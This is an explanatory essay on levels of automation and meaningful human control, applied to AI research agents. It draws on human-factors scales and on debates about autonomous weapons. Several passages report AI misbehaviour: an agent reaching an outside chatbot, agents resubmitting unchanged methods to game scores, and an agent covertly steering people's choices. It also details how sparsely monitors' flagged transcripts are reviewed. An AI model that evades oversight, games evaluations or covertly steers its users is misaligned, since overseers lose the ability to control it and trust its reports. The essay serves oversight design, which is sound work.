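# Levels of Automation Applied to AI Research Agents

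## What is being rated when a research project is called automated?

A level of automation grades how much of a decision or action people leave to a machine. Human-factors engineers, who study how people and technical systems work together, developed such levels for undersea vehicles, aircraft and power plants, where a computer does the detailed work and a person oversees it. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. Its ten levels run from a machine that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person.

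AI systems built on large language models now propose hypotheses, write and run the code for experiments, analyse the results and draft papers. People call the resulting projects "automated" whether or not a person chose the question, the measure of success and the budget. An automation rating therefore means little unless the rater specifies which decision it applies to.

### AI research agents and the five research stages

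An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out at least one stage of a research project and chooses its own next steps while doing so. This definition follows *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026). A program that only generates ideas qualifies if it chooses which papers to read and which ideas to develop. A chatbot that answers one question about statistics does not qualify, because a researcher decides everything before and after.

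Automated research systems are older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace them to the Robot Scientist programme of the early 2000s, which ran experiments in yeast genomics. Its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. These systems logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so other scientists could check each claim.

A research project has five stages: hypothesis (deciding what to test), design (deciding how to test it), execution (building and running the experiment), analysis (working out what the results show) and write-up. Some authors use finer divisions. Ding and colleagues have ten, most of which fit within these five stages. For example, ideation and literature review belong to the hypothesis stage, and coding belongs to execution. Their list also includes reviewing, which checks the other work, and closed-loop iteration,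 which uses the results to form a new hypothesis. Research is called closed-loop when a system's results determine its next experiment, whether or not a person approves each iteration.

### A running example

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a change in training data makes a language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to go along with users even when they are wrong. The group gives the job to a team of AI research agents. The agents have a small open model (one whose weights anyone can download) and enough computing time for 40 training runs, and they must write one paper at the end. Their main metric is the share of test questions on which the model drops a correct answer after a user insists on a wrong one.

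The project is invented but close to real work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy. The sycophancy team worked on a model with about two billion parameters. People chose the fault, the benchmarks (standard test sets), the formula for combining scores, the rules and the budget, which was roughly 30 minutes of training per attempt on one processor, for up to 48 hours. The agents chose which method to try, how to build the training data, and what to try next. Before each run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the text so that no agent could change it to fit the result. A monitor, rather than a person, checked the code before each run, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same AI model as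 the agents.

In the hypothetical project, the group could hand over everything between the question and the finished paper, or keep some of the decisions.

| Research stage | What the agents could do | Decisions a person might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Read earlier work and propose a change to the training data | Whether the question is worth 40 runs; which hypothesis goes forward |
| Design | Choose data mixtures, comparison runs and test questions | The main metric; how to divide the runs; what result would count against the hypothesis |
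| Execution | Write the code, launch the runs, restart the ones that crash | When to start and stop; any spending beyond the budget; which data and machines the agents may touch |
| Analysis | Score the trained models and estimate the effect | Which runs to leave out; whether the effect is real |
| Write-up | Draft the paper and its figures | Which claims to make; whether to publish; who answers for errors |

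Some of these decisions look clerical, and a busy group might delegate them without much thought. One example is how to divide forty runs among data mixtures. Testing four mixtures with ten runs each would give a fair idea of how much the score varies by chance. With one run for each of forty mixtures, the group would cover more ideas, but the best score would almost certainly be partly due to luck.

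### Supervisory control

If the group keeps a few of those decisions and leaves the rest to the agents, its members are doing what engineers call supervisory control. A person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes occasionally, while the machine does the detailed work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare this to an office where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the supervisor. In the strict sense, the computer also closes a control loop by itself, meaning that it acts, senses the effect and acts again without asking. An agent does this when it launches a training run, reads the error message, repairs the code and relaunches the run.

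Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of tasks: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. Teaching means putting the plan into commands that the machine can carry out, which for a research agent would be the written brief, the rules and the metric. While the machine works normally, the supervisor monitors it and makes constant small adjustments. Intervening is more drastic and means stopping a task, starting a different one or taking over by hand. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time. It is slower than monitoring, because lessons from a finished project reach the next plan only after a long delay.

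Accounts differ in how many tasks they list. Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) also includes discovering when the machine has failed or finished, and a list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has a separate entry for diagnosing problems. These additions are useful for research agents because a failed experiment can look like a finished one, as when a training run with a bug in its scoring code still produces a number.

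A person supervising a complex system cannot follow all events at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with the information available. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the system to present only what a particular decision requires, as clearly as possible, to flag conditions that need attention, and to suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results, none of which a folder of 40 training logs does.

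### Capability, permission and quality

A level of automation rates an agent's permission, which is how much it may do without being asked. Permission is different from capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and from quality, which is how good its results are. An agent can have plenty of capability and permission and still produce bad work. Supervisory control is a relation between a person and a machine, so nobody can determine it by examining the machine alone.

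Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that permission, which they call autonomy, is a design decision. They describe one imaginary agent working at five levels, with the same model, tools and surroundings at each, as the user's role shrinks from operator to observer. To them, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

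Data on real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work between stops (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, though a jump with each new model would be expected if capability alone were driving it. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The data cover one company's product, used mostly for software work, and time between stops is a rough measure because a better model may finish sooner. Still, the approval figures are hard to explain by capability, because they compare people with different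 amounts of practice.

Designers can only partly control how much a person is involved, though. If an agent gets stuck halfway, its user has to step in, whatever the designer intended. Long jobs tend to reduce human involvement, because a person can hardly approve every step when there are thousands. In Anthropic's sample of single actions by agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

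Even Feng, McDonald and Zhang have trouble separating permission from capability in measurement. They propose that an evaluator run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until the agent passes some threshold. The amount of help needed determines the level. This seems to test what the agent can do without help more than what its designers allow it to do.

The quality of automated research needs separate evidence because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a system can produce a manuscript without having discovered anything. The comparison may be weak, the run may be unrepeatable, a citation may be invented, or the result may have been picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 20 had public code, but only 9 had public random seeds or execution records, which a reader would need to reproduce a run. They also separate initiative (who picks the next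 action) from judgement (who decides whether a finding is new and valid). In the sycophancy project, for example, the agents might launch all 40 runs without being asked while a person decides whether the drop in sycophancy is real.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a strong result can reflect both capability and luck. For every fault with human proposals to compare, the agents' best method outscored the best idea from a group of 28 experienced researchers. But each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which can raise the top score by chance; the team counted this as cheating and excluded it. Better evidence of quality is that the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark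 the agents never saw.

### Meaningful human control

An agent's permissions can be broader in practice than they are formally. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. They note that the two carry similar risks if the user can approve with a simple click.

Campaigners and diplomats had already faced this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. A later background paper by Article 36 (2016) bases the phrase on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals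 it, without clearly understanding the situation, is not substantively in control. Article 36 went on to list the requirements for control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the goal, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) had already proposed a similar list in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, with more emphasis on testing the weapon and training its operators.

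In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give two necessary conditions for such control. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. The sycophancy metric could fail in the same way. It would give a perfect score to a model nobody wants, one that contradicts every user and so never drops a correct answer under pressure.

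The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. The same split could occur in a research group between the engineers who built the agents and the scientist who signs the paper.

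On this account, a person can be in the loop, with the machine waiting for their approval, and still lack control. Someone who has set up a system properly may also keep control without deciding each action. Control does not guarantee a good outcome, since people can use a well-controlled system for bad ends.

There is no agreed threshold for "meaningful", and Article 36 offered the word as a placeholder for a standard that states had yet to work out. A practical test for research agents is that a supervisor has meaningful human control over a decision if he or she has the relevant information, can understand it, has time to act, and can change the outcome. This test combines ideas from several sources, none of which states it in quite this form. The requirements for information and time come most directly from Article 36. The requirement for understanding draws on the tracing condition and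 on what Horowitz and Scharre write about trained operators. The requirement that the supervisor can change the outcome reflects Article 36's demand for timely intervention and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's warning that a person in the loop may have too few options to influence the process.

The test leaves out accountability and tracking, which depend on far more than the supervisor's position at the moment of decision. It also stretches the original idea, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant for activities that put basic rights such as life and physical integrity at stake. Their main example outside warfare is the self-driving car. A sycophancy experiment on a small model has much lower stakes, but approvals can become meaningless there for the same reasons.

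Suppose the agents finish their 40 runs and ask the scientist in charge to approve leaving six failed runs out of the analysis. This request is an approval gate, a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. If the request doesn't include the six runs' scores, the scientist lacks the relevant information. A scientist who has the scores but has never trained a model may not be able to tell a crash from an unwelcome result. If the paper is due in ten minutes, the scientist has no time to check. And if the agents have already deleted the data from the six runs, the scientist can't restore them to the analysis by refusing.

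## What do the ten Sheridan–Verplank levels say, and which of them keep a person in the loop?

An approval gate is one of several ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) listed ten such ways in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report mostly about vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and computers had become cheap enough to take over some of the work. The MIT laboratory was building an arm that could unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it in a box at the press of one button. The operator could interrupt the arm by pressing another button or taking hold of the control stick.

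An arm like that is neither manual nor fully automatic. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how much to automate, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended their original report to provide any.

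### The ten levels and their two wordings

Most later authors use the wording from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases it and applies each level to one decision in the sycophancy project. The small runs have finished, and the group must decide whether to train a final model for three days on the most promising data mixture.

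| Level | What the computer does | Launching the three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | The scientist picks a data mixture and starts the run |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agents list every mixture they could use; the scientist picks one and starts the run |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agents shortlist three mixtures; the scientist picks one and starts the run |
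| 4 | Suggests one option | The agents recommend one mixture; the scientist starts that run, a different run or none |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agents prepare the run and wait until the scientist approves it |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The agents announce the run at noon and start it at two o'clock unless the scientist objects |
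| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agents carry out the run and report it to the scientist |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The agents carry out the run; the scientist hears of it only by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agents carry out the run and mention it only if they see a reason to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agents decide whether to train at all, and continue whatever the scientist tells them |

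The 1978 wording differs from the later wording at several levels. At the original level 1, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer, which then carries it out. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels in the same way. A scientist who makes every choice and then submits the run to a computing cluster fits the original level 1 exactly but fits the later version less well, because there the computer offers no assistance.

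A single suggested option first appears at level 3 in the 1978 version of the scale and at level 4 in the 2000 version. At level 6, the computer in the 1978 version informs the human in "plenty of time" to stop the action, while the 2000 version allows only a "restricted time". At level 10 in the 1978 version, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and might still tell the human about it. The phrase about ignoring the human came later. The 1978 wording of level 10 is arguably more useful for research agents, because an agent takes over more by deciding which experiments are worth doing than by deciding when to launch them.

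Some versions differ even more from the original. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil-industry reference page, has a "revised" list of only eight levels, and at level 8 the computer does everything autonomously. Anyone who rates an agent at "level 8" therefore has to say which list they are using.

### What changes from one level to the next

At levels 1 through 4, the scientist starts the run. The levels differ in who produces the options and who discards them. At level 3, the agents do part of the selecting. If they reduce 40 candidate mixtures to three, the scientist makes the final choice but may never see the 37 they rejected. At level 4, the agents make the whole selection, and the scientist can still disagree with it.

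At level 5, the agents also carry out the work, but only if the scientist consents. At level 6, they can proceed unless the scientist objects. From level 7 upwards, they don't have to ask anyone, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out and when. The scale therefore covers reporting in much more detail than consent, which is what most arguments over research agents are about.

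Designers seem to use only part of the range. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software in which a person and a program explore data together, found only five of the ten levels in use. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and informs the human. One program worked at different levels in different modules. The sycophancy agents could likewise work at level 7 when restarting crashed runs and at level 5, which requires approval, for the three-day run.

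### In, on and out of the loop

People who find ten levels too many often use three, whose usual definitions come from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays in selecting targets and using force. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do so without human input or interaction.

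The US Department of Defense drew similar lines in Directive 3000.09, issued the same month, without using the word "loop". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapons include human-supervised ones, whose operators can intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

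For research agents, "using force" becomes "acting". At levels 1 to 5 a person is in the loop, because the run cannot start until someone has chosen or approved it. At level 6 the person is on the loop, because the agents act by themselves but someone can stop them. At level 7 the person could be on or out of the loop, depending on the action. At levels 8 to 10 the person is out of the loop, because the arrangement gives nobody the chance to stop the action. A scientist at level 8 can get back on the loop by asking for a full report every morning, but this depends entirely on the scientist's own diligence.

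A person who is in the loop for one decision may not be in the loop for the next. The Department of Defense classed some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a human picks the target, even though nobody guides the missile afterwards. A scientist who approves the three-day run and then leaves for the weekend is in much the same position. The launch was at level 5, but if the run crashes on Saturday and the agents change the learning rate to keep it going, that change is at level 7 or above.

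The word "loop" has different meanings in two other expressions. In closed-loop research, the loop runs from one experiment's results to the next experiment, so a laboratory can do such research with a person in the loop. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set its subgoals.

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that a person who has only watched a machine may be slow to notice a fault and clumsy at taking over. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its 2003 *Human Factors Design Standard* that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that losing active involvement may lead to slower responses in emergencies and eventually to lost skills. So a scientist may be on the loop under a project's rules, with a working stop button, and still be out of the loop in this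 psychological sense.

### Level 6: a limited time to veto

A level 5 system needs the scientist's approval before it acts, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead unless the scientist objects. Authors have interpreted level 6 in incompatible ways. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of how self-driving cars explain their actions, groups it with levels 4 and 5 as automation that carries out a suggestion only if the user approves. On that reading, level 6 would keep a person in the loop. Designing Buildings' *Automation*, an encyclopedia entry for the construction industry, says the computer informs the operator in case the operator wants to cancel, and sets no time limit.

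Real systems can also mix levels 5 and 6. The scoping review of visual analytics describes a program that sorts documents into topics, proposes merging or splitting groups of them, and gives the user a limited time to accept or decline. The time limit resembles level 6, but the program acts when the user clicks "accept", as at level 5. Rating such a system requires knowing what happens if the user does nothing.

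How much control a veto gives depends on how long the window is and whether anyone is there to use it. Two hours on a Tuesday afternoon may be enough to read the plan for the three-day run and look at the scores behind it, but a scientist who is asleep can't use a two-hour window that starts at three in the morning. A window of one full working day comes close to level 5, because the scientist will almost certainly see the request before it expires. The original phrase, "plenty of time", included this condition, but the later wording unfortunately dropped it.

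In aviation, there may be time for only a short veto window, or none. The FAA standard recommends that automation should not be able to overrule its user unless there is too little time for the user to decide. That exception rarely applies to research agents. If the three-day run starts at nine in the morning instead of three, the group loses six hours of computing time, which costs money but harms nobody. A group that sets a ten-minute veto on such a run has chosen speed over review when it could easily have allowed more time.

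In the same standard, the FAA recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It allows higher levels where uncertainty and risk are low. An experiment is uncertain almost by definition, but many of the decisions within it carry little risk, so the standard does not exclude level 6 or 7 for all research.

### Level 7: told afterwards

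*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives a real example of level 7 from aviation. Older systems only warned pilots that they were about to hit the ground, whereas automatic ground-collision avoidance takes control if the pilot does not react. The example also partly fits level 6, since a pilot who reacts first keeps control. No one would want the system to wait for permission.

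Level 7 can leave a person with a lot of control over a run or with none, depending on when the agents report it. Suppose the agents tell the scientist about the three-day run as soon as they launch it. If the scientist reads the message two hours later, sees a mistake in the data mixture and stops the run, the group has lost less than 3% of the 72 hours, and the scientist has provided real supervision. Under the strict wording of level 7, however, the computer reports only after it finishes the action. By then the three days of computing are used up, although the scientist can still discard the model and leave it out of the paper.

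Suppose the agents post the finished paper on a public server and then tell the scientist. Readers may already have copies, and a withdrawal notice will not reach all of them. The scientist's name has appeared on claims that he or she never checked. The scientist also can't fully undo the agents' actions if they delete the only copy of the raw data or email a company about a supposed security flaw. A good test is the Department of Defense's condition for supervised weapons, under which a person told afterwards is on the loop only if he or she can still step in before unacceptable damage occurs.

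The ten levels have no separate level for a person who watches while the machine works. The five-level scale in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021), numbered 0 to 4, has one. At level 3, the system executes automatically, reports progress as well as results, and lets the human intervene at any time. At level 4, the system decides everything and the human is not in the loop. For a long training run, this difference matters far more than the one between Sheridan–Verplank levels 8 and 9.

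Intervention also takes time, even when everyone is awake. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run wasn't shut down for another 2.5 hours. A delay of that length would be about 4% of a three-day training run, but an agent sending data to an outside service could finish in a fraction of that time.

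Other reviews are slower. Anthropic has reported that it almost always reviews agent transcripts within a week, and within a few days when it has just started using a new model. That is quick enough to catch a recurring problem, but a three-day run could easily end before anyone reads its transcript.

### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, adapted the idea of levels to the control of attacks. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he described five levels and said which he could accept.

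| Sharkey's level | Division of work | Nearest Sheridan–Verplank level | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | 1 | Acceptable |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2 or 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
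| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Even at his level 1, Sharkey required that the person be aware of the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have time to think about whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and be able to call it off quickly. A list of targets can be compatible with those conditions, as long as the person examines the targets and is free to reject them all.

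Sharkey rejected the arrangement in which a person must approve each attack, although that person is in the loop by every definition given above. His reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. When the program presents one target for approval, the person starts from the program's conclusion. A time limit makes this worse because the person has no time to doubt that conclusion.

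Sharkey's argument does not depend entirely on the stakes, so part of it applies to research, where most decisions are not lethal. It would be unreasonable to forbid agents from proposing a training run and asking for approval, but a scientist who gets a well-written request to launch one particular run also starts from the agents' conclusion. If the agents showed their three best candidates, with the scores and the reasons against each, the scientist could compare them. On this view, level 3 can leave a person with more control than level 5, and the extra effort is probably worthwhile for an expensive or irreversible decision.

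### How much can one supervisor review?

Automation bias would be a problem even for a supervisor with one request a day. Most supervisors of research agents have many more. Suppose the sycophancy group expands to 40 agents, each of which makes six consequential decisions a day, such as launching a long run or excluding data. If one scientist needs five minutes to review each decision, the day's work is

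40 agents × 6 decisions × 5 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.

A scientist who can spend six hours a day on review will get through 72 of the 240 decisions, or 30%. The scientist could properly review every decision from only 12 agents. Five minutes is also optimistic for a decision such as leaving six failed runs out of an analysis, because the reviewer may have to open the logs.

The level determines what happens to the other 168 decisions. At level 5, the agents wait. Forty agents share 72 approvals a day, so each gets fewer than two instead of the six it could use, and the project moves at about 30% of its possible speed. If the six decisions would otherwise have filled an agent's day, the agent now sits idle for about 70% of it. At level 6, the agents go ahead once the veto windows close, so 168 decisions take effect without anyone having looked at them, even though the group's rules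 require a human check on each decision at both levels.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session may be waiting for its next assignment rather than for approval, or its user may have gone home. Still, waits this long tempt companies to remove approval gates. If 80% of a project's elapsed time is waiting, agents that did their own work instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. Removing all the waiting would make it five times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

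When agents do not wait for a person, people see very little of what the agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so the platform probably produces between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts went to review.

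These reviews are meant to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and do not show how often researchers check the science. Software filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts before Anthropic's reviewers pick their 50, so the 50 are not a random sample. A company could learn more from 50 well-chosen transcripts than from 5,000 random ones. But Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps, so it is hard to know how well the 50 are chosen.

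Reading all the flagged transcripts would be expensive but conceivable. At five minutes each, 100,000 transcripts take about 8,300 hours, or a week's work for about 280 people reviewing six hours a day. Approving every consequential decision the agents make would take far more people. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent made six such decisions a day, and one person could supervise 12 agents, the company would need 2,500 full-time supervisors.

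A small review team is also easy to overwhelm. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting and set off more flags in the meantime.

### From approval to rubber stamp

A supervising scientist with 240 requests and six hours can avoid both a queue and unreviewed decisions by spending 90 seconds on each request. Formally, every request is then handled at level 5. In 90 seconds the scientist can check that a request names a data mixture and stays within the budget, but cannot find out whether the comparison run used the same test questions. If the scientist approves everything that looks complete, the agents effectively make the decisions, and the project works much as it would at level 7, except that the scientist still clicks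 to approve each request.

Pistillo and colleagues say that the volume and speed of agents' work force reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more agents. There are signs of rubber-stamping. AI companies have reported that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. In a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic, people making research decisions worked with an AI agent that covertly favoured one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. That figure needs to be compared with what the same people would have chosen unaided, because the favoured option may sometimes have been the more attractive one anyway. It is at least consistent with Sharkey's worry about approval. Handing the review to more agents avoids the rush, but then a person no longer gives the consent, and the reviewing agents may have the same blind spots as the agents they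 check.

Alternatively, the scientist can accept reviewing only 30% of the decisions and choose which 30%. A random sample works well for catching repeated mistakes. If five of the day's 240 decisions are bad, and the scientist recognizes a bad decision on sight, a 30% sample has about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If only one decision is bad, the chance is 30%, which is too low if that decision is to publish a false result.

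The scientist might first set aside the decisions that nobody can undo and keep them at level 5 or lower. If there are 24 of these, reviewing them at five minutes each takes two hours. The other 216 decisions could run at level 7, and the scientist could spend the remaining four hours checking a random 48 of them, or about 22%. If the agents sort the decisions, they control what the scientist sees, and a sorting mistake could let an irreversible decision run at level 7. It is safer for the research group to list the irreversible decisions in advance (anything that deletes data, contacts outsiders, publishes or exceeds a fixed budget) and have ordinary software enforce the list.

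## Why rate four functions separately, and what does automating each do to the supervisor?

The ten levels grade how a person and a machine share a decision, but they cover little of the work leading up to it. The scientist who approves the three-day run in the sycophancy project relies on scores the agents collected and a summary they wrote. If the summary omits a test on which the recommended mixture did badly, the launch is still at level 5 and the scientist still approves it, but the agents largely decided the outcome when they chose what to report.

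In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing such work into four functions, each with its own level of automation. The table illustrates them with air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart.

| Function | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system lists all aircraft in order of priority | The system shows only the aircraft it rates as important |
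| Analysing information | The system extends each aircraft's current course on the screen | The system combines courses, speeds and weather into a warning of a conflict |
| Selecting a decision | The system lists several ways to avoid the conflict | The system picks one |
| Implementing the decision | The controller radios the instruction to the pilot | The system sends the instruction itself |

The levels can differ widely within one system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the example of THAAD, an American missile-defence system that is highly automated in gathering data, analysing them and selecting a response, but leaves the launch to a person. Rating the four functions separately shows this difference, which a single number would hide.

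The ten Sheridan–Verplank levels fit decision selection best, because most of them concern options, suggestions and approvals. Acquiring information needs a different scale. A system that hides the less important items is more automated than one that ranks them, since a person can scroll down a badly ordered list but can't inspect items that never appear.

### Choosing a level for each function

Unlike the ten levels, the four-function model comes with a design procedure. A designer chooses a function, proposes a level for it, and then asks what that level would do to the person working with the machine. There are four primary criteria:

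- Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the work takes up. Automation often reduces it, but a system that needs a lot of setting up at a busy moment can add to it.
- Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It can suffer under automation because people notice changes less readily when they did not make them.
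- Complacency is trusting a machine so much that one stops checking it. A machine that is almost always right encourages it more than one that often fails.
- Skill loss is the decline in a person's ability to do the work by hand after a long time without practice.

If the proposed level does badly on these criteria, the designer revises it. A level that does well must still pass two secondary tests, the reliability of the automation and the cost of its errors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. Suppose one in every 100 restarts by the sycophancy agents interrupts a healthy run and wastes $20 of computing time. The expected loss is 20 cents per restart, so a high level is easy to justify. The same error rate would be much more worrying for a decision to publish. The designer repeats the steps until the level meets all the primary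 and secondary criteria.

This procedure has no formula for trading a lighter workload against a loss of skill, so two careful teams could choose different levels. But it makes designers consider the supervisor early. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) criticises a common alternative, which is to automate everything the computer can do and give the person whatever is left. The leftover tasks may be fragmented and hard to train for.

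Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied their model to future air traffic control systems. They recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the system is reliable. For selecting a decision, they accepted high levels only where the risk is low. Otherwise, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option (level 4). The FAA gives the same advice in the standard described earlier. If designers automate a risky decision beyond that level, the controller should still carry out part of the action by hand, as a last chance to reconsider.

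A flight experiment gives some support to keeping that last step manual. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a course and monitored for signals by hand while a computer found and identified targets. The computer also released the weapon under full automation, but the pilot released it under partial automation. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, although the task was the same in both conditions. Controlling the release may have made them more attentive to their other tasks.

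### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared functions more systematically by having 30 people do a simulated control task with different kinds of help from a computer. Kaber and Endsley had described what appears to be the same experiment two years earlier. The four functions in the study differ slightly from those of the later model. Monitoring roughly matches acquiring information, while generating options and selecting one both belong to decision selection. The study also uses its own ten levels, so the numbers in this table are not Sheridan–Verplank numbers.

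| Endsley and Kaber's level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
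| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The participants were university students, and the task resembled a simple video game. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

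Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions that tested all three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

When the automation was working, students got through the most boxes if the computer helped only with implementation, as in Action Support and Batch Processing. Performance was worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Who selected the option made no significant difference. However, the number of boxes that reached the centre was highest under Manual Control and lowest under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, where the computer did at least part of the planning.

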